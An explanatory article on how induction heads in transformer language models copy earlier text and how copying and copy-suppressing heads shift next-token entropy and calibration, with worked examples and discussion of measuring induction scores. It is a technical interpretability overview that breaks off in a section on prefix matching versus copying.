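# Induction heads and the confidence of language models

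## What a transformer computes and what its confidence means

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Almost all well-known language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through layers of small components. Some of these components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described them in toy transformers with two layers, as part of an early attempt to work out the procedure a model carries out from its weights.

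Copying can change which token the model ranks highest. It can also change the model's confidence, which is how far that token is ahead of the others. Tracing a change in confidence to particular components requires some knowledge of what the components do and a computable definition of confidence.

### From one token to 50,257 scores

As an example, we can follow the last token of the text "The cat sat on the" through GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Interpretability researchers still use it often because it is small. Like most current language models, it is decoder-only, which means that what it computes at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

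The model first looks up "the" in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds another vector for the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention head and neuron adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Later components cannot overwrite this sum, but they can add a vector that cancels part of it.

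Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. An attention head uses one matrix, $W_{QK}$, to set where it reads from, and a separate one, $W_{OV}$, to set what it writes. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head at position $i$ computes a match score with every position $j$ up to and including its own, and turns the scores into weights:

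$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ (after a normalisation step like the one described below), and $d_h$ is the head's internal size, often 64 or 128. The softmax, a function that comes up again at the output, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position $i$:

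$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

A head at "the" might put most of its weight on "sat" and write something computed from the vector there. Since the weights must sum to one, a head still attends somewhere when no token has useful information, often to the first token of the text. All the heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

The second step in each layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron has a vector of input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, an activation function $g$ and a vector of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$. It multiplies the stream by its input weights to get a single number, passes the number through $g$ (plus a bias, which one can ignore here), and adds the result times its output weights to the stream:

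$$n = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{contribution} = n\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Training fixes the direction of $w_{\text{out}}$. The text at hand changes only $n$, that is, how hard the neuron pushes along that direction.

After the last layer comes the final LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, whose experiments come up repeatedly below, write it as

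$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m(x)$ is the mean, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that one can fold into the next matrix. The Llama models use a close variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. In both versions the division has a side effect. If some component adds a long vector to the stream, the divisor grows, and everything else in the stream comes out smaller.

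Finally, the output matrix, $W_U$, turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, we can split any logit into a contribution from each head and each neuron, a technique called direct logit attribution. The split works only if we treat the LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, which it isn't. Stolfo and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis can easily miss a component that acts mainly by changing the divisor. Their main example is the entropy neurons, which adjust confidence this way.

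### Three numbers for one distribution

The softmax turns logits into probabilities. For logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ it gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit makes no difference, since the extra factor cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same amount does make a difference, and a good deal of what follows depends on it. Take a made-up vocabulary of four tokens, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and then the same logits cut in half:

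| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Half the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.810 | −0.21 | 1.5 | 0.551 | −0.60 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.110 | −2.21 | 0.5 | 0.203 | −1.60 |
| floor | 0 | 0.040 | −3.21 | 0 | 0.123 | −2.10 |
| moon | 0 | 0.040 | −3.21 | 0 | 0.123 | −2.10 |

Halving the logits doesn't change the order of the tokens, so "mat" is still the prediction. But it spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. Confidence here means how concentrated the next-token distribution is, so the model has become less confident.

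The usual measure of this is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is 1.39 for four tokens and about 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary. In the example the four terms are 0.171, 0.242, 0.129 and 0.129, so the entropy is 0.67. With the halved logits it is 1.17. A simpler measure is the top-token probability, $\max_i p_i$, which falls from 0.81 to 0.55.

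The third number is the log-probability of the correct token, $\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, where "correct" means the token that comes next in the text. Its negative is the loss, which training reduces. If the next token is "mat", the log-probability is −0.21 and the loss is 0.21, while if it is "moon", the loss is 3.21.

All these figures are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and some compute entropy from only part of the distribution. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports bits and sums over only the top few tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) uses the log-probabilities that commercial interfaces return and groups the missing tokens as "other", so its entropies are probably slightly low. Anyone with the model's weights, as with GPT-2, can avoid this problem by computing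 the whole distribution.

### Being sure and being right

Entropy and top-token probability do not depend on what comes next. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 whether the next word is "mat" or "moon". The log-probability and accuracy, the share of cases in which the top token is correct, do depend on it. *Token Buncher* (2025) makes the same distinction between entropy and perplexity, a common score equal to the exponential of the average loss. A model can be very confident and wrong, so a fall in entropy alone does not show that the predictions improved.

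Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy over many predictions, so a single prediction can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard test, which is that a classifier should be right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Formally, a calibrated classifier satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid c\,] = 0$, where $c$ is the top probability and $y$ is 1 when the top choice is correct and 0 otherwise.

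Calibration can also be defined using entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its average loss on human text. In the four-token example, if "mat" really follows 81% of the time and the others follow at their stated rates, the average loss is 0.67, the same as the entropy. If the true rates are instead 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the average loss is 1.21, well above the entropy, and the model is overconfident. The halved logits would reduce that loss to 1.10.

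This is also the basic reason to expect calibration from training. An overconfident model could lower its loss simply by making its probabilities less extreme, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this sort would help. They assume that real training gets close to this point, which they consider plausible and partly support with theory. Base models, which have had only the initial training on next-token prediction, do typically have well-calibrated next-token probabilities. In more than 650 question-answering experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were nearly always calibrated on whole answers too, provided that they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident when they were.

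Cao and colleagues found that in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters, entropy was well above the loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. This need not be a contradiction, because the models were continuing their own output, where small errors accumulate, rather than predicting the next token of human-written text. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises the loss, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little entropy. Findings about confidence in GPT-2, a base model reading human text, may therefore not carry over to a chatbot.

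Entropy is only a proxy for confidence. Stolfo and colleagues say they have no precise definition of confidence and rely on "rough proxies". Entropy and top-token probability can disagree. A distribution split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while one with half its probability on a single token and the rest spread evenly over a thousand others has an entropy of 4.15, although the top probability is 0.5 in both.

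The other difficulty is that a model's confidence in its tokens can differ from its confidence in the meaning of its answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* notes that a model may put high probability on each token as it writes and still give a different answer each time it is asked. A model can also be unsure of the next token but sure of the answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the entropy of the first token would reflect a choice of phrasing rather than doubt about the city. To measure uncertainty about meaning, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same and compute the entropy over the groups. The token-level measure is the natural one for studying copying, since an induction head raises the score of a particular token, but it shouldn't be taken as a measure of what the model "knows".

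### Certainty on repeated text

When a model continues text it has already seen, its certainty rises sharply. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages that occurred twice in a row, and both entropy and average loss dropped on the second copy. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) followed generated loops through their first ten cycles and also found rising certainty, as the probability of the chosen token climbed and the entropy settled at low values. These curves differed between loops in a "natural" setting and loops in an in-context-learning setting, even where the output tokens were identical, which suggests that the rise in certainty may have more than one cause.

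The falling loss shows that the extra certainty is justified when text repeats exactly. In ordinary text, though, a repeat can break off at any point, and a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on that token is 6.9 nats. We would therefore expect training to produce some components that raise certainty when text repeats and others that restrain it. The question is which components do which, and whether induction heads only raise certainty.

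Ablation is the standard way to test how a component affects a model's confidence. Researchers run the model again on the same text with the component's output replaced, for instance by zero or by its average, and measure how the next-token distribution changes. If entropy rises when a head is ablated, that is some evidence that the head had been lowering it. The strength of that evidence depends on what replaces the head's output and on what happens when other heads are ablated instead.

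## How induction heads copy and how copying raises certainty

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then followed 34 transformers through training, including large ones with MLPs, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Their definition of an induction head, which much later work relies on, describes how a head behaves on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. An induction head attends to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

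The tokens are random so that ordinary language statistics don't help predict them. A head that raises the probability of the right token here must be applying the general rule that if B followed A before, B will follow A again, whatever A and B are. An attention head cannot carry out this rule alone.

### Two heads and one repeated name

In the example text "Greta Holm sold the boat because Greta", we treat each word as one token, though a real tokeniser would probably split some of them. The name is made up, so the model has no stored association between "Greta" and "Holm". Anything that makes "Holm" likely as the next word has to come from the text.

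The circuit begins with a previous-token head in an early layer. At every position, this head attends to the position just before and adds a vector computed from the token there. The residual stream at each position then carries the token itself and a mark for the token before it:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greta | none |
| 2 | Holm | after "Greta" |
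| 3 | sold | after "Holm" |
| 4 | the | after "sold" |
| 5 | boat | after "the" |
| 6 | because | after "boat" |
| 7 | Greta | after "because" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 7 it compares the current token, "Greta", with the marks at all seven positions. The mark at position 2 matches, so the head attends to position 2, where the token is "Holm". It then writes a vector that raises the logit of "Holm".

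Without the marks, a head that matched identical tokens would attend to position 1 and copy "Greta", producing "Greta Greta". The previous-token head shifts the match by one place, so the model continues the phrase instead of repeating the word.

The matching half of the induction head is its query-key matrix, $W_{QK}$. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and leave out the MLPs, the normalisation and the position vectors. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one place back, the stream that the induction head reads at position $j$ is

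$$x_j = e_j + e_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

The match score between position 7 and position $j$ then contains the term

$$e_7 \left[\, W_{QK} \left(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\top} \right] e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If its weights give a large value for two identical tokens and a small one otherwise, the score is high only at positions that immediately follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose the scaled score is 6 at position 2 and 0 at the other six positions. The softmax then gives position 2 a weight of $e^6/(e^6+6)$, or 0.985.

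The output-value matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes. With nearly all its attention on position 2, the head adds roughly $e_2 W_{OV}$ to the residual stream, which changes the logits by $e_2 W_{OV} W_U$. In a copying head, the largest entry of that vector is the one for the token at position 2.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. The need for K-composition explains why they found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. All heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so a head in a one-layer model can't use another head's output to find a match. The one-layer models did copy, but more crudely. Their heads raised the logits of tokens from earlier in the text wherever the statistics of the training data made those tokens plausible, regardless of which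 tokens had preceded them earlier.

Elhage and colleagues checked for both matching and copying in the weights of a two-layer model. They computed the eigenvalues of the matching matrix and of the copying matrix, where a positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some combination of tokens matches itself or raises its own logits. The induction heads had mostly positive eigenvalues in both. The test is approximate, since a matrix can copy on average and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to. Other circuits are also possible. In models that keep position information in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, a head could instead find the position of the earlier occurrence and attend to the one after it. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads only by what they do, so a head can meet the definition however it finds the match.

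Later work suggests that training reaches the two-head solution readily. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified transformer on a minimal copying task and proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of its parameter space. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into one shared vector. Five of its 192 heads were induction heads, all in layer 12, and they seemed to follow previous-token heads, as in the two-head solution. That classification rests on attention patterns, which are weaker evidence than the weights for whether one head feeds the other.

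### From a higher logit to lower entropy

An induction head raises the copied token's logit, and the softmax then gives that token more probability. This increase in certainty doesn't require any other attention head or neuron.

Suppose four tokens are possible and all have a logit of 0. Each has a probability of 0.25, and the entropy is 1.39 nats. If an induction head adds 3 to the logit of one token, that token's probability becomes

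$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 3} = \frac{20.1}{23.1} = 0.87$$

and the other three fall to 0.043 each. The entropy drops to about 0.53.

The same calculation works for any starting probability when expressed in odds, the probability of a token divided by the probability of all other tokens combined. Adding $\delta$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^{\delta}$. In the example, the odds rise from 1:3 to 6.7:1.

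The effect of this push depends on how probable the other tokens are. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely, the same push of 3 raises the copied token's probability from 0.002% to 0.04% and lowers the entropy by less than 0.001 nats. Raising the probability to 87% would take a push of about 12.7. In ordinary text, most of the vocabulary is usually already very unlikely, so a moderate push can have a large effect.

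A push can also make the model less certain. In the earlier example of the cat, the logits for "mat", "sofa", "floor" and "moon" were 3, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the earlier text contains "sat on the moon", so that an induction head raises "moon":

| Change | Top token | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mat | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Add 3 to "mat" | mat | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Add 3 to "moon" | mat and moon tie | 0.46 | 0.97 |
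| Add 6 to "moon" | moon | 0.94 | 0.24 |

With a push of 3, the copied word draws level with the word that the model would otherwise have predicted, and the entropy rises. It takes a stronger push for copying to win outright and make the model confident again. For a small push to the logit $z_k$ of token $k$, the change in entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\,p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

Entropy falls only when this is negative, which requires $-\ln p_k$ to be smaller than $H$. The copied token must therefore be less surprising than the average token drawn from the distribution. "Moon" starts with $-\ln p_k = 3.21$ and the entropy is 0.67, so raising it a little makes the model less sure. An induction head always favours the token it copies, but whether that adds certainty depends on what the rest of the model predicts.

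Models generally have several induction heads, and their contributions to a logit add up. Two heads that each add 1.5 have the same effect as one that adds 3. This is slightly inexact because the heads' output also changes the final LayerNorm's divisor.

### How much certainty a match warrants

A single matching token is weak evidence about what comes next. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common English words in random order, followed by the middle word again. They averaged the next-token probabilities over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words. Several models, including the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The base version of Mistral favoured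 repeating the word itself, and Llama only slightly favoured the successor.

Even the favoured word got little probability. With one induction head switched off, the tuned Mistral gave it about 4%, the tuned Qwen about 0.4% and the tuned Llama less than 0.1%. An even spread over the 500 words would give each word 0.2%. Switching off more induction heads mostly lowered these figures further. These low probabilities seem reasonable, because after 500 words without repetition, one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to start again from the middle.

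A longer match is better evidence of what comes next. Suppose the text is "Greta Holm sold the boat to Greta Berg. Then Ivan sold the car to Greta". A head that matches only "Greta" could attend to either "Holm" or "Berg", which fit equally well. If it splits its attention evenly, a push of 3 becomes roughly 1.5 for each name. In the four-token example, each name would then have a probability of 0.41, and the entropy would be 1.17 instead of 0.53. A head that also matched the word before "Greta" could put the whole push on "Berg", because "to Greta" has occurred only once before and "Berg" followed it.

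GPT-2 Small appears to have a head for matching more than one token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in its layer 5 using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into features that are each active on relatively few inputs. The top features of head 5.1 responded mostly to long matches, where the text contains "ABC" and later "AB", and C is the natural continuation. Those of head 5.5 responded mainly to short matches. This difference might explain why models have so many induction heads that look redundant, but the evidence comes from reading through each head's top ten features, not from a measurement over all text. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible mechanism in some two-layer models, where an early head attended a little further back than one token. They presumed that this let later heads match on more than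 one word.

Common words make the problem worse, because "the" or "New" can have many different successors within a single text. A fixed rule that copied whatever followed "the" last time would often be wrong, and strongly favoring that word would greatly increase the model's loss. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on synthetic sequences and attributes their success to induction heads whose attention adapts to the context. Without those heads, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance.

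The match can also be approximate, because the match score is a product of vectors and a token with a vector similar to the current one also gets a fairly high score. Olsson and colleagues write this looser rule as $[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$, where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$. They found that heads that met the strict definition on random tokens also took part in more abstract pattern completion. On that basis, they proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as the fall in loss as a model gets further into a text.

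"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents its strongest evidence for small models without MLPs, where it includes both ablations and an account of the mechanism. For the largest models, it presents mainly correlations, such as induction heads forming at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. Copying probably raises certainty less when the match is approximate, because a similar context is a less reliable guide than an identical one, but the correlations do not test this.

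### Copying whole words

Many words consist of several tokens, and a head that copies one token at a time has to locate the matching position in the earlier text for each one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that appear to copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

To tell the two kinds of head apart, they used words such as "waxwing", which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a random sequence, the word, and then the same sequence again, so the word was due to come next. They took a head's output at the end of the second copy and inserted it into a prompt whose first half held unrelated tokens. The immediate next token was "w", so if this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, the head must have carried information about the rest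 of the word. For token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of words and measured the effect on the immediate next token.

Feucht and colleagues tested four models with around 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the two rankings had little overlap in all of them. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept heads attended to its last, "ane". They also measured how much single heads raised the probability of the second token of a random string. The largest effects were at most a third of those for real words, so the concept heads do not simply copy several arbitrary tokens at once.

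Concept heads and token heads are useful for different tasks. When Feucht and colleagues ablated concept heads in Llama-2-7b, the model got worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at verbatim copying. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still copy lists of English words because either kind of head was enough for that. With 32 token heads ablated, it closely paraphrased a sentence from Nabokov that it was asked to repeat. The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

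Concept heads seem to copy information that is fairly independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

The two routes should therefore affect token-level certainty differently, although Feucht and colleagues did not measure entropy. A token head raises the probability of one particular token. A concept head may raise the probability of several ways of putting the same thing, which would concentrate probability on one meaning but still spread it over a few words. Once the first token of a word is in place, the concept head would make the remaining tokens more certain. Either kind of head could produce low entropy on a repeated passage, so ablating only the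 heads with high scores on random tokens would leave part of the copying intact.

### Heads that suppress copying

Words tend to recur within a text, but not usually straight away. After "All's fair in love and", for example, a model might wrongly copy "love". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that one attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), mainly suppresses such copies.

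At the word "and", components in earlier layers have already raised the score of "love" as the next token. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and writing a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more of the probability for "war". This is nearly the opposite of what an induction head does. L10H7's query carries the token that the model is about to predict instead of the current token, and the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to instead of raising it.

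The weights support this across nearly the whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated what L10H7 writes when it attends to a given token, and in 85% of cases that token was among the ten it lowered most. They also calculated which token the head attends to while the model predicts a given one, and in 96% of cases it was that same token. They then deleted everything the head does except these two functions. On ordinary web text, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution. That calculation shows little about when the head acts and how strongly, which McDougall and colleagues leave unexplained.

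L10H7 also stands out in direct measurements of confidence. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final logits and recomputed the entropy. By this measure, most heads in GPT-2 Small lower entropy, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 raise it, with L10H7 having the most noticeable effect. These three heads also reduce the model's overconfidence, measured as the gap between its calibration curve and perfect calibration, while most heads increase it.

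The earlier example shows why suppressing a copied token can help. An induction head has raised the token's probability to 0.87, with an entropy of 0.53. If a suppressing head takes 1 off its logit, the probability falls to 0.71 and the entropy rises to 0.92, but the copied token is still the model's top prediction. Suppose copies in this kind of context are right 71% of the time, and the other three tokens share the rest equally. The suppressing head would then reduce the average loss from 1.01 to 0.92, because the model's confidence would match its accuracy.

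L10H7 is active on the same repetitions that activate induction heads. On repeated random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that followed the current one last time, more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. Olsson and colleagues had already found heads of this type in large models and called them anti-copying heads. The certainty measured on repeated text is therefore the net result of heads that raise the copied token's score and heads that lower it. This also complicates ablation. When an experimenter removes a copying head, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the effect of the removal is smaller than expected.

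Models other than GPT-2 may also suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models. In the word-list experiment, Bajaj and colleagues found that ablating randomly chosen heads often made the models more likely to copy. They suggest that some heads outside the induction group normally counteract or dilute copying. Their experiment does not identify those heads, so it is only a guess that any of them work like L10H7.

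Copy-suppressing heads can also raise certainty, because lowering the score of an unlikely token reduces the entropy of the distribution. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives an example from very small models that sort lists of numbers. One head resembles a copy suppressor, but it works alongside the copying head in the same layer and so cannot respond to that head's output. It raised the correct logits and made the model slightly more confident. McDougall and colleagues note that the reduction in overconfidence may be a side effect of copy suppression, and that heads like L10H7 may form simply because early layers copy too freely.

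Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, offer some support for that second explanation. They tested Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs once, but early in training the models preferred "John". After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one in only 32% of cases, even though its loss on ordinary text was falling.

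A set of heads was already copying the repeated name at this stage. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name, the preference for "John" weakened in every model they tested. When they swapped the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. These are not necessarily induction heads. The prompt ends with "to", and "to" is followed by "the" earlier in the sentence, so the induction rule would predict "the" rather than a name.

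The suppressing head formed later. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that suppresses the repeated name most at the end of training put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name at step 2,000. At step 3,000, it put 85% there. Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, changing nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

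One would expect this order if suppression develops in response to copying, although Dahiya and Blondin note that they have not shown why copying comes first. They measured the difference between two logits, not entropy. In their sentences, suppression makes the model more confident in "Mary" over "John", but after a confident copy like "love" it makes the model less confident.

### Copying with fewer induction heads

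In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (October 2026) found that models with a separate component for copying copied better despite having fewer induction heads. This suggests that certainty on repeated text does not come only from induction heads.

Their models add a Copy-Paste head next to the usual output matrix. Despite its name it is not an attention head in one of the layers. It works on the final state at each position, compares the current position with all positions so far, and gives each a weight, much as attention does. To get the probability of copying a given token, it adds up the weights of all the positions where that token occurs. The model then mixes the two predictions:

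$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{CP}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the distribution from the usual output matrix and $p_{\text{CP}}$ is the distribution from the Copy-Paste head. The model sets $\lambda$ separately at each position, so it can copy heavily at one position and not at all at another.

The Copy-Paste head also raises certainty directly, but it adds to a token's probability, whereas an induction head raises the token's logit, and the resulting probability depends on how many other tokens are plausible. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the Copy-Paste head points entirely at one token, that token gets a probability of at least 0.8, whether the rest of the model spreads its probability over four tokens or fifty thousand.

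Godey and Artzi trained ordinary models and Copy-Paste models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, in the same way and tested them on sequences of random tokens repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention went to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. On sequences of 128 tokens, the Copy-Paste models had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15, but the Copy-Paste models still copied better. The versions in which some or all layers can attend to the whole text predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length.

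The ordinary models got worse as the repeat moved further away. At a length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 nats on the second half, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess. To do worse than a uniform guess, the model must have put its probability on the wrong tokens, so it was overconfident on text that it could in principle have copied exactly.

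Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to the Copy-Paste head's effect on training. The usual output matrix compresses the training signal from tens of thousands of tokens into a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. In a 135-million-parameter model, they found that this removed over 99% of the signal's size. The Copy-Paste head gives the signal a second path into the model, and when they blocked that path, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes have a vocabulary of only 257 symbols, so they don't need this compression, and they gained nothing from the extra head.

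So the number of induction heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies. The result does not show that a model can copy without matching the current text against earlier text, because the Copy-Paste head does that matching itself, which requires information from the layers below about what came before each token. The result also reveals little about what the 13 to 15 heads do in the ordinary models, which have no other component built for copying and may depend on them heavily.

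## Measuring how active an induction head is

To find a model's induction heads, researchers usually give it a sequence of random tokens twice in a row and record where each head attends during the second copy. A head's induction score is its average attention, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. Some papers call this the prefix-matching score.

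If the sequence has $N$ tokens, the second copy starts at position $N+1$. The token at position $i$ of the second copy last occurred at $i-N$, so the token that followed it is at $i-N+1$. In the version that Bajaj and colleagues use, the score is the average of these attention weights:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Take the sequence A B C D A B C D, so that $N$ is 4, and a head with these attention weights:

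| Position | Current token | Position after the earlier occurrence | Token there | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 2 | B | 0.9 |
| 6 | B | 3 | C | 0.8 |
| 7 | C | 4 | D | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.8. The formula skips position 8 because the token after the first D is already part of the second copy. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) include that position and divide by $N$. If the head's attention weight there were 0.4, its score would be 0.7. With hundreds of tokens, including the extra position hardly changes the score.

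The length of the sequence matters more. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every token so far scores about 0.09 with 8 tokens, 0.03 with 20 and less than 0.001 with 1,000. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used 8 to 20 in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of which training data produces induction heads. They put the noise floor, the score of a head that has not yet learned to match, at about 0.1. Part of that is probably due to the short sequences, so the same score can mean different things in different papers.

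### What random tokens rule out

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token without matching the two occurrences. For example, in "Greta Holm sold the boat because Greta", a head that always attended to surnames would attend to "Holm". In a random sequence, the token after the earlier occurrence has no such feature to attract attention.

The right token is always $N-1$ positions back, though, so a head that always attended exactly that far back would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. Chen and colleagues draw a new length for each sequence and average over 100 sequences, which makes this explanation of a high score unlikely. With a single length of 1,000, a head would attend at exactly the right distance only by an odd coincidence.

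The test also contains only exact repeats, so heads that mostly match similar tokens and the heads that copy whole words may get low scores. The score also doesn't separate heads that need one matching token from heads that need two or three. In the second copy, nearly every token before the current one matches too, so all of these heads attend to the same place. Because the second copy never departs from the first, the score doesn't measure what a head does when a repeat breaks off.

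### Choosing a cut-off

The score ranges from 0 to 1, with no natural threshold for calling a head an induction head. Godey and Artzi count every head that scores above 0.3. Kuleshova and colleagues take the five highest-scoring heads, and Chen and colleagues take the top three in one of their comparisons. Bajaj and colleagues ablate anywhere from 1 to 300 heads, starting with the highest-scoring, instead of choosing a single cutoff.

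These rules can pick out very different groups of heads. The smallest model that Chen and colleagues studied has 24 heads, so their top three make up 12.5% of the total. Llama-2-7b, one of the models in "INTRYGUE", has 1,024 heads, so the top five make up about 0.5%. Selecting a fixed number of heads can also include some that score barely above chance. A fixed threshold avoids this, but the number of heads that pass then depends on the length of the sequence.

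The number of heads that count as induction heads also depends on how researchers compute the scores. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores per model from 0.26 for Qwen to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral, and they note that most heads in a model score about the same. With a standard deviation of 0.06 around Mistral's average, nearly all of its heads would pass the 0.3 threshold. Godey and Artzi found only 13 to 15 such heads in their ordinary models. The reason for this large difference is unclear. The two studies used different models and sequences, but it would be surprising if the typical head in Mistral put half its attention on one token out of more than a thousand. The ranking of heads within a model is probably safer to use than their scores.

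### Attention to a token and the copying of it

Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to do both prefix matching and copying, but the induction score measures only prefix matching. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, can therefore get a high induction score because it attends to the token whose logit it lowers.

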